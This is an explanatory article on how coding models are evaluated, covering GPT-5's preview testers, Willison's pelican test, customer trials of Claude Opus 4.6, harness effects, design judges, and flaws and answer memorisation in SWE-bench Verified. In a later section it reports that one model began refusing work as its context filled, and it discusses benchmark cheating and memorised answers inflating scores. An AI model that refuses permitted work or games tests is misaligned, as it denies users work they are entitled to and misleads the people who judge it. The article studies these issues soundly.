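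Hylak called GPT-5 "unequivocally the best coding model in the world", but he found it worse at writing than GPT-4.5 and perhaps GPT-4o. He guessed that most non-developers would not appreciate it for a few months. Raindrop had an interest in the model's success because it began offering some customers an agent built on GPT-5 the morning he wrote. After two weeks of daily use, Willison (2025) named GPT-5 his new favourite model and said it "rarely screws up", but he saw no dramatic departure from earlier models.

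### The pelican test

Willison spent much of the filmed session on drawings of pelicans. He introduced the test in October 2024 and has since given new models the same prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image written as code, with instructions such as "draw a circle of this size at this point". The model has to work out where the wheels, the frame and the bird's legs belong, usually without seeing the result.

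The pelican-on-a-bicycle test is partly a joke, and Willison (2026) calls it "my deeply unscientific benchmark". In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said he used it because he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. Anyone can see whether the pedals in a drawing connect to the bicycle. In November 2025 he still ranked GPT-5 first because its bicycle had spokes and a properly shaped frame, and its pelican's legs reached the pedals.

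Readers often ask Willison whether companies cheat on his well-known test by training their models on pelicans. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that he would catch them by asking for drawings of other animals on other vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, has denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran Willison's check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 pairs three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model scored them from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd among the 48 pairs. Because some pairs are harder to draw, Castillo also adjusted for difficulty. After this adjustment, no company's model did significantly better on the pelican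 on a bicycle than its other drawings predicted.

The study had only enough data to expose crude cheating. Its margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so it would miss a smaller advantage. It also could not detect whether a company trains its models to draw SVGs in general, as Google openly does, because that training would improve all the drawings together. The OpenAI model it tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, came after the GPT-5 that Willison tried, so the results can't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

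Even an honest drawing is little evidence of how well a coding agent does its main work, which takes many steps in a large codebase. Wang's first thought after the filming was "we're gonna need better vibe checks". He argued that a single request with little tool use could not show what had impressed him in his old codebase. He also joked that the websites these models make always have blue and purple gradients. He proposed a blind comparison instead, in which open-source maintainers rate how models perform on real tasks in their own projects.

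### The launch and the backlash

Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* said GPT-5 "landed with a thud despite strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers". Users posted examples of the model making simple mistakes in math and geography. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that developers complained of worse performance.

Many complaints were about OpenAI removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning, and had little to do with the quality of the new model. Some users had relied on a particular model for their way of working, while others had treated one as something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI promised to restore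 GPT-4o for paying users, raised their usage limits and said it would show which model had answered each request. Altman admitted that removing models users depended on had been a mistake.

Browne, one of the developers in the video, also makes YouTube videos about AI and programming. He had praised GPT-5 enthusiastically, and viewers accused him of promoting it for OpenAI. He then published a second video, which Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes as "an apology video that isn't really an apology". In Birchtree's account, Browne said that the released GPT-5 was not the GPT-5 he had tested, and denied that taking part in the launch had influenced him. Wang also noted that Browne's opinion of the model changed after the release.

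### Why the testers and the public disagreed

Much of the disagreement arose because testers and the public used GPT-5 for different things. The five developers mostly judged it on code, and Axios agreed that it did best at coding. But many of ChatGPT's about 700 million weekly users wanted help with writing, advice, or company. Hylak had noticed that the model wrote poorly and predicted that non-developers would be slow to appreciate it, so the preview gave some warning. But an afternoon of programming probably could not have shown OpenAI how users would feel about losing GPT-4o.

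Experts in other fields were also less impressed than the developers. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, complained about people with early access who praise any model, and preferred testers with good track records in their own subjects. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement at mathematics, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find GPT-5 good at forecasting. Neither opinion contradicts Hylak's judgement of the model's programming ability.

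The router explains many of the simple mistakes. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" was a group of models, some fast and cheap, others slower because they reasoned before answering. A router chose between them for each request, and it broke for part of launch day. Willison's *GPT-5 rollout updates* reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Testers who had used the stronger models directly would not have encountered this fault.

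The difference between the models was large. The business professor Ethan Mollick pointed out, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), that GPT-5 with the most reasoning came first on Artificial Analysis's ranking, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning came below the older GPT-4.1. Even when the router was working, Mollick found that it treated one hard problem as easy about two thirds of the time. Two people could therefore ask GPT-5 the same question, get answers of very different quality, and both describe their experience accurately.

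But the router operated in ChatGPT, and some programmers who avoided it by using the API, through which other software sends requests to a model, were unhappy too. One of them, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, compared coding with GPT-5 through the API to a lottery. Opinion was divided among users of the code editor Cursor, some of whom found the model too slow there. Several people said they had to ask the model to think hard before it performed well, so their settings may have caused some of the trouble.

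Birchtree attributed the testers' enthusiasm to the setting. An invitation to headquarters, a secret model and a part in the launch video would make most people more enthusiastic, whether or not they noticed. Birchtree admitted to a similar reaction, having been much more excited when recording a podcast at an Apple event than on an ordinary call. The setting probably affected the tone of some early praise, but it is less likely to explain the praise as a whole, because Mollick and the economist Tyler Cowen, who were not among the five, also had early access and were just as enthusiastic. Willison attended the same paid session and still wrote a measured review. He had used the model for two weeks by then, which suggests that longer use can correct an overly favorable first impression, though he may just be a more cautious reviewer.

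Brief use misled GPT-5's critics too. Wang argued that most of the early negative reactions came from people who had not used the model for real work. He had taken part in the launch, which gave him a reason to favour this explanation, but programmers' opinion of GPT-5 did recover. By September, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version for its coding agent, he was describing a major shift in GPT-5's favour. Scores had barely changed on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug repairs in public software projects. GPT-5-Codex solved 74.5% of 500 tasks, and GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of a 477-task subset. Wang attributed the shift partly to better tools around the model and partly to qualities that benchmarks missed, such as persistence on long tasks and quick answers to easy ones. After testing the released GPT-5 for a week, Understanding AI had also called it the most capable model its reviewer had used,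 but not a breakthrough.

OpenAI had learned in May not to trust users' approval too much, so it could not simply treat their complaints about GPT-5 in August as proof that the new model was worse. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, and some users who missed GPT-4o may have missed its flattery. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would expect such a backlash if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy. Some users rejected that explanation and said they preferred GPT-4o for creative work. In October OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer tone again, according to The Decoder.

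Browne's explanation, that the model had changed, is possible but has the least evidence. The preview models did change several times in the two weeks before launch, so his first impression may well describe an earlier checkpoint. But if the final version had been much worse at coding, the other early testers should have noticed. After the launch Hylak called ChatGPT "really bad right now", but he still considered GPT-5 fantastic in the API with the right harness. His account fits a fault in the product better than one in the model. A late change could still have harmed the particular tasks Browne cared about. Checking this would require the version he used in July, and no public comparison between the preview versions and the released model exists. The lack of such a comparison mattered again in a dispute over late model changes in November 2026.

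## How companies that build coding products test a candidate model, late 2025 to 2026

Companies that sell coding products have to do more with early access than the developers at the GPT-5 preview did. Their customers expect the new model in the product on launch day, so they must quickly find out whether it works with their tools and on their customers' projects. Most combine vibe checks with private benchmarks, and some later run live tests on their users. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 is a useful example because four days later Anthropic published accounts from four customers who had tried it early.

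### The early test of Claude Opus 4.6

Bolt.new and Lovable both sell services that build a website or app from a written request. Anthropic reported that Bolt.new's staff opened a chat channel for the test but kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other. This made any agreement between them better evidence. Meanwhile, an automated platform tested the model on build quality, bug fixing, understanding of existing code, and design. By the end of the first day, the team had a shared document of test apps and specific observations.

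One bolt.new developer had a faulty waterfall graph that the previous model had failed to fix in at least five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The app was sending eight searches at once to the customer database HubSpot, and some other queries bypassed the code that kept the app within HubSpot's request limit. A diagnosis this specific is unlikely to be luck, and the developer could check it.

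It is weaker as a comparison between the two models. A model that fixed this bug in 45% of attempts would fail five times in a row about once in twenty. The developer also chose the bug because the old model had failed on it, so the new model could only do as well or better. Testers who test only problems the old model failed to solve will not notice tasks the new model does worse than the old one.

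Ben Lafferty, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, had Opus 4.6 port a large library from TypeScript to Ruby. The model wrote a shim, a thin layer of code that let the Ruby version run against the library's existing tests. It then ported almost the whole specification in one go, checking its work against those tests. A port makes a good test because the right behaviour is already defined. But the model also wrote the shim, and a fault in it could let wrong code pass, so a careful tester would read the shim first.

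Another Shopify engineer, Paulo Arruda, asked the model to move something into a different menu, and it added many details that he had not requested but liked. A programmer who wanted only the move would have had to review the additions and perhaps remove them, so one tester can praise this habit while another complains about it.

Lovable's evaluation team ran Opus 4.6 on benchmarks of design and complex tasks, while engineers set aside time for vibe checks. Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead, returned to a side project involving subway maps and itineraries that earlier models could not finish, and found that Opus 4.6 "went further than others". On launch day, Lovable (2026) announced that the model made its product 21% better on its app-building benchmark and ran twice as long on complex tasks. It did not report the number of tasks or a margin of error.

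Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass 90% on the legal benchmark used by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. It scored 90.2%, and an in-house lawyer who tried it was also positive, finding its output "smart and analytical". The lawyer had run only one query, though, so the benchmark score should count for much more.

### CodeRabbit's procedure

CodeRabbit sells a product that reads proposed code changes and comments on likely bugs. CodeRabbit's *Behind the curtain* (2025) describes how the company adopts a new model over several weeks, in more detail than Anthropic's customers gave.

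CodeRabbit first looks for a role for the model, because its product uses different models for different jobs. A new model might be good at analyzing difficult code changes but not at writing summaries. Staff then set up dozens of experiments that vary the wording of the instructions, the amount of surrounding code the model sees, and the randomness of its output.

They run these experiments on an internal set of reviews and measure coverage (the share of known bugs the model finds), precision (usually the share of its comments that are correct), signal-to-noise (useful comments compared with distracting ones) and latency (the waiting time).

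These measures can conflict. Suppose a test set contains 100 known bugs. Model A writes 150 comments, 60 of which each identify a different bug, so its coverage is 60% and its precision is 40%. Model B writes 80 comments, 50 of which each identify a different bug, so its coverage is 50% and its precision is about 63%. A finds ten more bugs, but programmers have to dismiss 90 useless comments instead of 30. If they stop reading the comments as a result, B is the better reviewer.

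CodeRabbit's staff also read the comments and compare them with those from the best model already in use. Other models rate the comments' tone, clarity and helpfulness. When the new model has an annoying habit, staff adjust its prompts. If a comment sounds too apologetic, for example, they may show it to a model along with the original prompt and ask what to change. During this phase CodeRabbit also reports bugs and inconsistencies to the model's developer.

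The rollout starts with CodeRabbit's own teams, moves to a small group of customers, and then expands through random assignment. CodeRabbit spreads the new model evenly across types of organisation, sizes of codebase and complexity of changes, because a model that received mostly small, simple changes would look better than it was. Staff watch how often programmers accept the model's suggestions, how long reviews take, how many fail, and whether users react badly. If any of these gets worse, they return to the old model or limit the new one while they investigate. After a full rollout, they still read a random sample of comments every day.

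Products that suggest code as the programmer types also need speed tests, because even an excellent suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Evaluation Guide* tells staff to measure response times from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and to simulate heavy traffic before GitLab supports a model.

CodeRabbit's full procedure is too long for a few days of early access, so results published at launch come mostly from the offline tests. CodeRabbit had early access to GPT-5 and published its evaluation on launch day in *Benchmarking GPT-5* (2025). Its *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught only about 4% more of the labelled bugs than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but 20% more on harder reviews that involved several files. These gains are relative, so if Sol had caught 50 bugs out of 100,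 a 4% gain would mean two more.

CodeRabbit called the result early and directional. It published figures for coverage but not for false alarms, so readers can't tell whether Astra found the extra bugs by commenting more. CodeRabbit also calculated that Astra would cost 2.5 times as much as Sol for the same number of tokens.

### Why the same model does better in one harness than another

Companies adapt their prompts because a model's results depend partly on the harness. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes how the harness in Microsoft's code editor builds a new prompt before each request from the instructions, the user's message, project information and the results of earlier steps. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier steps with a summary.

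A model can also be a poor fit for the harness's editing tools. Heule and Katz of Cursor explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Either kind of model can use either tool, but it needs extra reasoning and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it used in training. A product with only one editing tool would put some models at a disadvantage.

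How the harness handles long conversations can matter even more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 repair tasks with room for only 20,480 tokens at a time. With the full conversation in order, the model solved 43. When the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the model repeated itself or stalled, it solved 72. The tight limit made the harness unusually important. Opus 4.6 can take up to a million tokens, but long projects can fill even a large window.

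Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter under ordinary conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. One of their examples is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both scores from a public leaderboard, and such comparisons seldom show how much a score varies between runs of the same test.

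Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much the harness affects results. They ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Switching models altered 26%. No harness was consistently best. On 391 other tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% in the three harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three other models and 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the harness only 0.3%, while most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance.

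These results count against the view that the harness usually matters more than the model, at least for ordinary repair tasks and well-developed harnesses. But Liu and Han also found that the harness had large effects with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached its length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

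Cost differs more consistently between harnesses than success rate does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the most expensive harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the cheapest. A company that pays for those tokens could reasonably reject a harness that uses too many, or a model that uses too many in the company's own harness, even if the success rate is acceptable.

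A product company can therefore mistake a poor fit between a model and the harness for a weakness in the model. Cursor starts with the harness of the most similar existing model and spends weeks adjusting it, so its first scores for a new model come from a harness designed for a different one. Small private benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Liu and Han calculated that a test on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A company with only a few days to test should at least repeat its runs before it complains to the developer.

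Microsoft has published unusually detailed figures on what tuning a harness can achieve. According to Kasper, model developers often give Microsoft checkpoints before release so that it can adapt its prompts and tools, but the published experiment took place after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Microsoft had noticed that the model searched and reread files too much before making an edit. With OpenAI's help, VS Code (2026) tested two new sets of instructions on users for two weeks, while a control group kept the old instructions. One new set added a short reminder to search less, and the other laid out in detail what the model should do before and after its first edit.

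| Change from the old instructions | Short reminder | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first edit | −2.9% | −5.7% |
| Time to first edit, 95th percentile | −1.9% (not significant) | −9.3% |
| Tokens per request, 95th percentile | −5.2% | −7.6% |
| Tool calls per request | −3.2% | −8.5% |
| AI-written code still in the file after 10 minutes | −0.40% (not significant) | −0.44% |
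| AI-written code that survived until the user saved it to the project's history | −0.48% (not significant) | +0.68% (not significant) |

Microsoft adopted the detailed instructions. With them, the model was faster and used fewer tools, although OpenAI had not retrained it. The slight fall in surviving code was barely significant, and with 14 comparisons in the full results, one such finding could easily be due to chance. But both sets of instructions produced almost the same fall, which makes it a little more credible. Even if the fall is real, users deleted or rewrote only about four more characters in every thousand, which is minor compared with the time saved. Code that survives may still contain bugs, however, because users may not notice them for weeks.

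### How companies test design

Design tests also begin with a fixed set of requests, such as "build a booking page for a doctor's practice". Each model writes the code for a page, and the test software opens the page in a browser and takes screenshots. A person or another model scores the screenshots against the request. For example, the OpenDesign benchmark in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) contains 840 cases. One judging model scores an image of each page, another operates the page and scores its interactive design, and the benchmark averages the results.

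Judges usually work from a rubric, a written list of what to look for. *MM-WebAgent* (2026) uses three general criteria: whether the layout follows the request, whether the style is consistent, and whether the page as a whole is balanced and readable. A rubric for the booking page could be more specific. For example, judges could check whether a patient can see the available appointments without scrolling, and whether the button that confirms a booking stands out from the one that cancels it.

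Specific rubrics make model judges much more reliable. In *WebVR* (2026), model judges agreed with design experts 59–67% of the time without a rubric and 77–87% of the time with one written for the particular page. The models being tested had to recreate a page from a video, so the judges had an original to check against. A good rubric is harder to write for a new design, because there is no original and two very different pages may both be right.

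The evidence on whether model judges can replace people is mixed. In *ProductWebGen* (2026), automated judges' scores matched those of 20 design experts about as well as the experts' scores matched each other, though that is a low standard if the experts often disagreed. The earlier *WebDevJudge* (2025) concluded that model judges could not effectively replace human evaluation of web development.

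An experiment by Claire Vo, one of the developers at the GPT-5 preview, helps explain the disagreement. In *Building a Custom Benchmark for Sonnet 5*, Vo (2026) gave five models identical requests for product plans, prototypes, page sketches, code and short chat replies. The prototypes and sketches included a doctor's scheduling app and a mobile habit coach. Vo scored about 64 outputs without knowing which model made each one, mainly on whether they were good enough to ship. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also scored the outputs against rubrics.

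The two rankings were almost opposites. The model judges put Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 5 joint first, while Vo put Sonnet 4.6 first and Gemini 3 Pro last. The judges found broken functions, unfinished work and ignored requirements that Vo had missed in quick visual reviews. Vo gave lower scores to pages that were cluttered, generic or unpleasant to use.

Both judging models were also contestants, which is a design flaw, but neither came first in the automated ranking, so favouritism does not explain the result. Vo then made a combined ranking that gave personal scores 70% of the weight. Gemini 3 Pro came second in it, which is hard to reconcile with its last place in Vo's own ranking and the narrow spread of the judges' scores, so the separate rankings are more informative.

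Both kinds of judge miss some faults. A screenshot can't show whether a form saves its data, and a judge that clicks through the page once may not try it on a phone or over a slow connection. Human reviewers get tired and have their own tastes. Companies can reduce these problems by testing the form with a program, having several people judge the appearance, and giving them enough time to use the app.

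Lovable tests its model judges as well as the candidate models. *The model picker is a dead end* (Lovable, 2026) explains that the company compares human opinions, model judges' scores and the rankings it expects from outside evidence, then inspects the apps when these disagree. In one comparison, a model judge ranked a "hollow" app near the top, so Lovable recalibrated the judge. Staff dropped another judge because it gave opposite scores to two nearly identical apps. Lovable might have missed both problems if it had looked only at average scores.

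Lovable builds each app more than once because a single beautiful result may be luck. It ran each task five times when testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Lovable (2026) reported at the September launch. At high reasoning effort, Fable 5.1 scored 3.5% higher than Fable 5 on design and 17.2% higher on improving existing apps, but 2.7% lower on building apps from scratch. All three differences were statistically significant.

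Lovable's post advertised both gains in its opening paragraphs but reported the loss only in a table. The advertised 31% cost saving applied to work on existing apps, while design tasks cost 7.8% more. The table is still valuable because it shows that a model with better visual taste did not produce better new apps overall. Based on the results, Lovable sent Fable 5.1 the longer and more complex jobs, as well as sessions that had got stuck.

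### What can be traced to a tester

The customers Anthropic quotes add little support to its statement that testers "directly shape" the model it ships. Arruda said that Anthropic "listens and iterates" when Shopify finds problems, but described no problem from this test. Lafferty, who usually has substantial feedback, had none this time.

Anthropic did acknowledge one weakness in its launch announcement, which was that Opus 4.6 could think too long about simple tasks. It suggested that users lower the effort setting from high to medium, and did not describe a change to the model. A tester may have reported the problem, but Anthropic introduced the advice while discussing its own engineers' experience.

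Other companies name the faults they found, but describe remedies in their own products. Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its context window filled up, because the task seemed too big. They called this "context anxiety" and reduced it by changing Cursor's prompts. Lovable found a model rereading files it had already seen, and told it to rely on what it had already read. In Microsoft's experiment, the developer also influenced the customer's product, because OpenAI helped improve VS Code's instructions.

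CodeRabbit comes closest to supporting Anthropic's statement. It says its conversations with model developers "sometimes" lead to changes in the model itself, but gives no example. This is plausible, since a developer has good reason to fix a fault that several large customers report. But in a test lasting only a few days, a developer could more easily choose a different checkpoint, change a default setting, or save the complaint for the next model. If Anthropic meant this kind of influence, its statement may well be true.

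Longer tests leave more room for retraining. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition, which makes coding models and the coding agent Devin, admitted that the current checkpoint of its next model overthought problems and checked its own work excessively. It gave a small group of users early access so that their feedback could guide further training. Cognition had found these faults itself, and it had not yet shown that the feedback improved the model. But because it disclosed the faults before release, outsiders could check whether the released version was better.

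Developers can also test a candidate model with large numbers of ordinary users. In August 2025, the coding tool Cline offered a stealth model called Sonic for free. In *New Stealth Model in Cline*, Baumann (2025) told users that their usage would "help refine its development". A developer can learn more from thousands of real sessions than from a handful of comments, but when Baumann made the announcement, users' sessions had not yet influenced the model.

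Praise is much easier to trace than changes. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin praised Opus 4.6 for its design quality and autonomy in the company's launch-day post, and Anthropic printed nearly the same remark four days later. In the announcement, Notion's AI lead called Opus 4.6 "the strongest model Anthropic has shipped", a quotation that Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* reprinted. Such remarks show that a customer is willing to endorse the model publicly, but readers can't tell from them how many testers disagreed, because the developer chooses whom to quote.

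OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* quoted Silas Alberti of Cognition, who said that Cognition was integrating the model into Devin "on launch day". A week later, OpenAI repeated the remark in a post for business customers, below a sentence about what customers were doing in the first days after the release. A reader could easily mistake it for new evidence from that week. The remark did include some useful detail. Alberti said that Devin's test videos had become easier to follow and its reports more concise, which other users could check, unlike the claim of "state-of-the-art performance" on Cognition's private benchmark.

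### Customers' interests and the value of their evidence

A company that builds on other companies' models benefits from early access because it can adapt its product in time for the launch, while a rival without access has to start that day. It also gets a chance to influence the model and to be named in an announcement that many potential customers will read. There may be direct income as well. TBPN Digest's *Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that the share of CodeRabbit's free users who became paying customers doubled to about 30% when OpenAI launched o1-preview. Gill expected another large increase from GPT-5. A company in this position benefits from public excitement about a new model, even if it tests the model honestly.

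Some testers also compete with the developers. Anthropic, in *Working at the frontier*, called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. But Cursor earns money both from Anthropic's models and from persuading users to choose its own, which is a reason to doubt its neutrality. Its Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In July 2026 Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relayed a report by The Information that Cursor and SpaceXAI planned to launch a joint model, and argued that Cursor no longer had a structural reason to stay neutral.

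Despite these interests, tests on customers' real work are still the best evidence of how useful a coding model will be. Public benchmarks mostly contain clearly described problems, often bug fixes, whereas programmers ask for many kinds of work in a few vague words. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains how Cursor builds its private benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' own sessions. Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies a realistic task and a known solution. One task is an error report followed by the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will correct them.

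Cursor also checks suspicious results. When Claude Fable 5 scored a record 72.9%, the evaluators wondered whether it was cheating, so they read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had solved them without cheating.

Tests like these can reveal differences that headline scores don't show. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week with very similar benchmark results. Lambert observes in *Lecture 12* that people learned how the models differed by using them, including how they behaved over long tasks. Product companies see such behaviour every day and lose customers if they misjudge it. Cursor records how much of a model's code users keep, and whether they go on to the next feature or come back with an error message. A company may praise a disappointing model at launch, but continuing to use it for customers' work would be costly.

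Outsiders can't verify most of this evidence. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes programmers' complaints that they could not find out what CursorBench contained or how it worked. Cursor has a good reason for secrecy, since developers could train models on published tasks, but secrecy also makes a bad test harder to criticize. Publishing a few retired tasks with their scoring rules would help. The results also depend on the product. A model that handles requests from Cursor's professional engineers well may be a poor choice for Lovable's customers, many of whom want a working app without reading any code.

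The most convincing evidence also tends to come late. Before a launch, secrecy usually limits a company to offline tests and trials with a small group of staff or trusted users. Large A/B tests and records of what code users keep come after the launch. They can still change which model a product uses, but not whether the developer releases it.

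## From passing tests to mergeable code: the coding benchmarks of 2026

Outsiders can't check private tests such as CursorBench, so launch announcements also include scores on benchmarks that many companies use. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects, was a standard choice until early 2026. OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Newer benchmarks also grade whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which SWE-bench Verified's tests did not measure.

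### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

Each task starts from a real problem that someone reported to one of 12 Python projects and that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix. It then writes a code change, and the evaluator runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is correctly fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, so a failure means the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

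For example, if the issue is that a calendar rejects 29 February in leap years, the first set would enter that date. The second would check that the calendar still accepts ordinary dates and rejects 30 February.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many unfair tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some issue descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes or failed because of how the evaluator had set up the computer. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three working independently on each. In August 2024 it released the 500 tasks that passed review as SWE-bench Verified.

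### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the small gain, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

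The auditors found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to fix a diagram tool that ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide. In one, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues in a single change, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

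The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, still well above the 5–10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score about 84%, so by February the best models had little room left for legitimate improvement.

Models could still pass some of the faulty tasks if they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

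OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and another model graded how much each answer revealed. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word, and Gemini produced a task's description and fix from its ID number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a second judging model checked the worst cases for this.

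These examples prove that the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, so it is uncertain how much this raised their scores. It recommended that developers instead report results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. OpenAI found in its probe that models had memorized some answers there too, but this was much rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

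### Whether maintainers would merge the passing solutions

Code that passes even a fair test may be hard to read or fit poorly with the rest of the project. METR measured how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

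The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only about 68% of these. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR treated 68% as a full score. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

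After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not properly solve the problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR made the comparison easier for the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though a project would normally require tests. But the models were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the faults.

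The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and METR's maintainers found only one task in which the tests had rejected an acceptable change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI's auditors looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular failed solutions, many of which were wrong. A sample of 27 tasks is also too small to rule out a considerably higher rate. Together, the studies suggest that the tests rejected some good code, but far more often accepted code that maintainers would refuse.

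### FrontierCode

On 8 June 2026, Cognition, the maker of Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that directly grades whether code is mergeable. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's experiments as one reason for the benchmark. They also thank Shawn Wang, who had called for maintainers to judge models on their own projects after the GPT-5 preview.

More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They chose the tasks by hand, including work that had originally taken several code changes and requests that had never been formal issues, whereas builders of earlier benchmarks had mostly collected single code changes automatically. The full set is called Extended, the 100 hardest tasks form Main, and the 50 hardest form Diamond.

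Each prompt is short, with a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and the project's general rules on tests, formatting and style. The model has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

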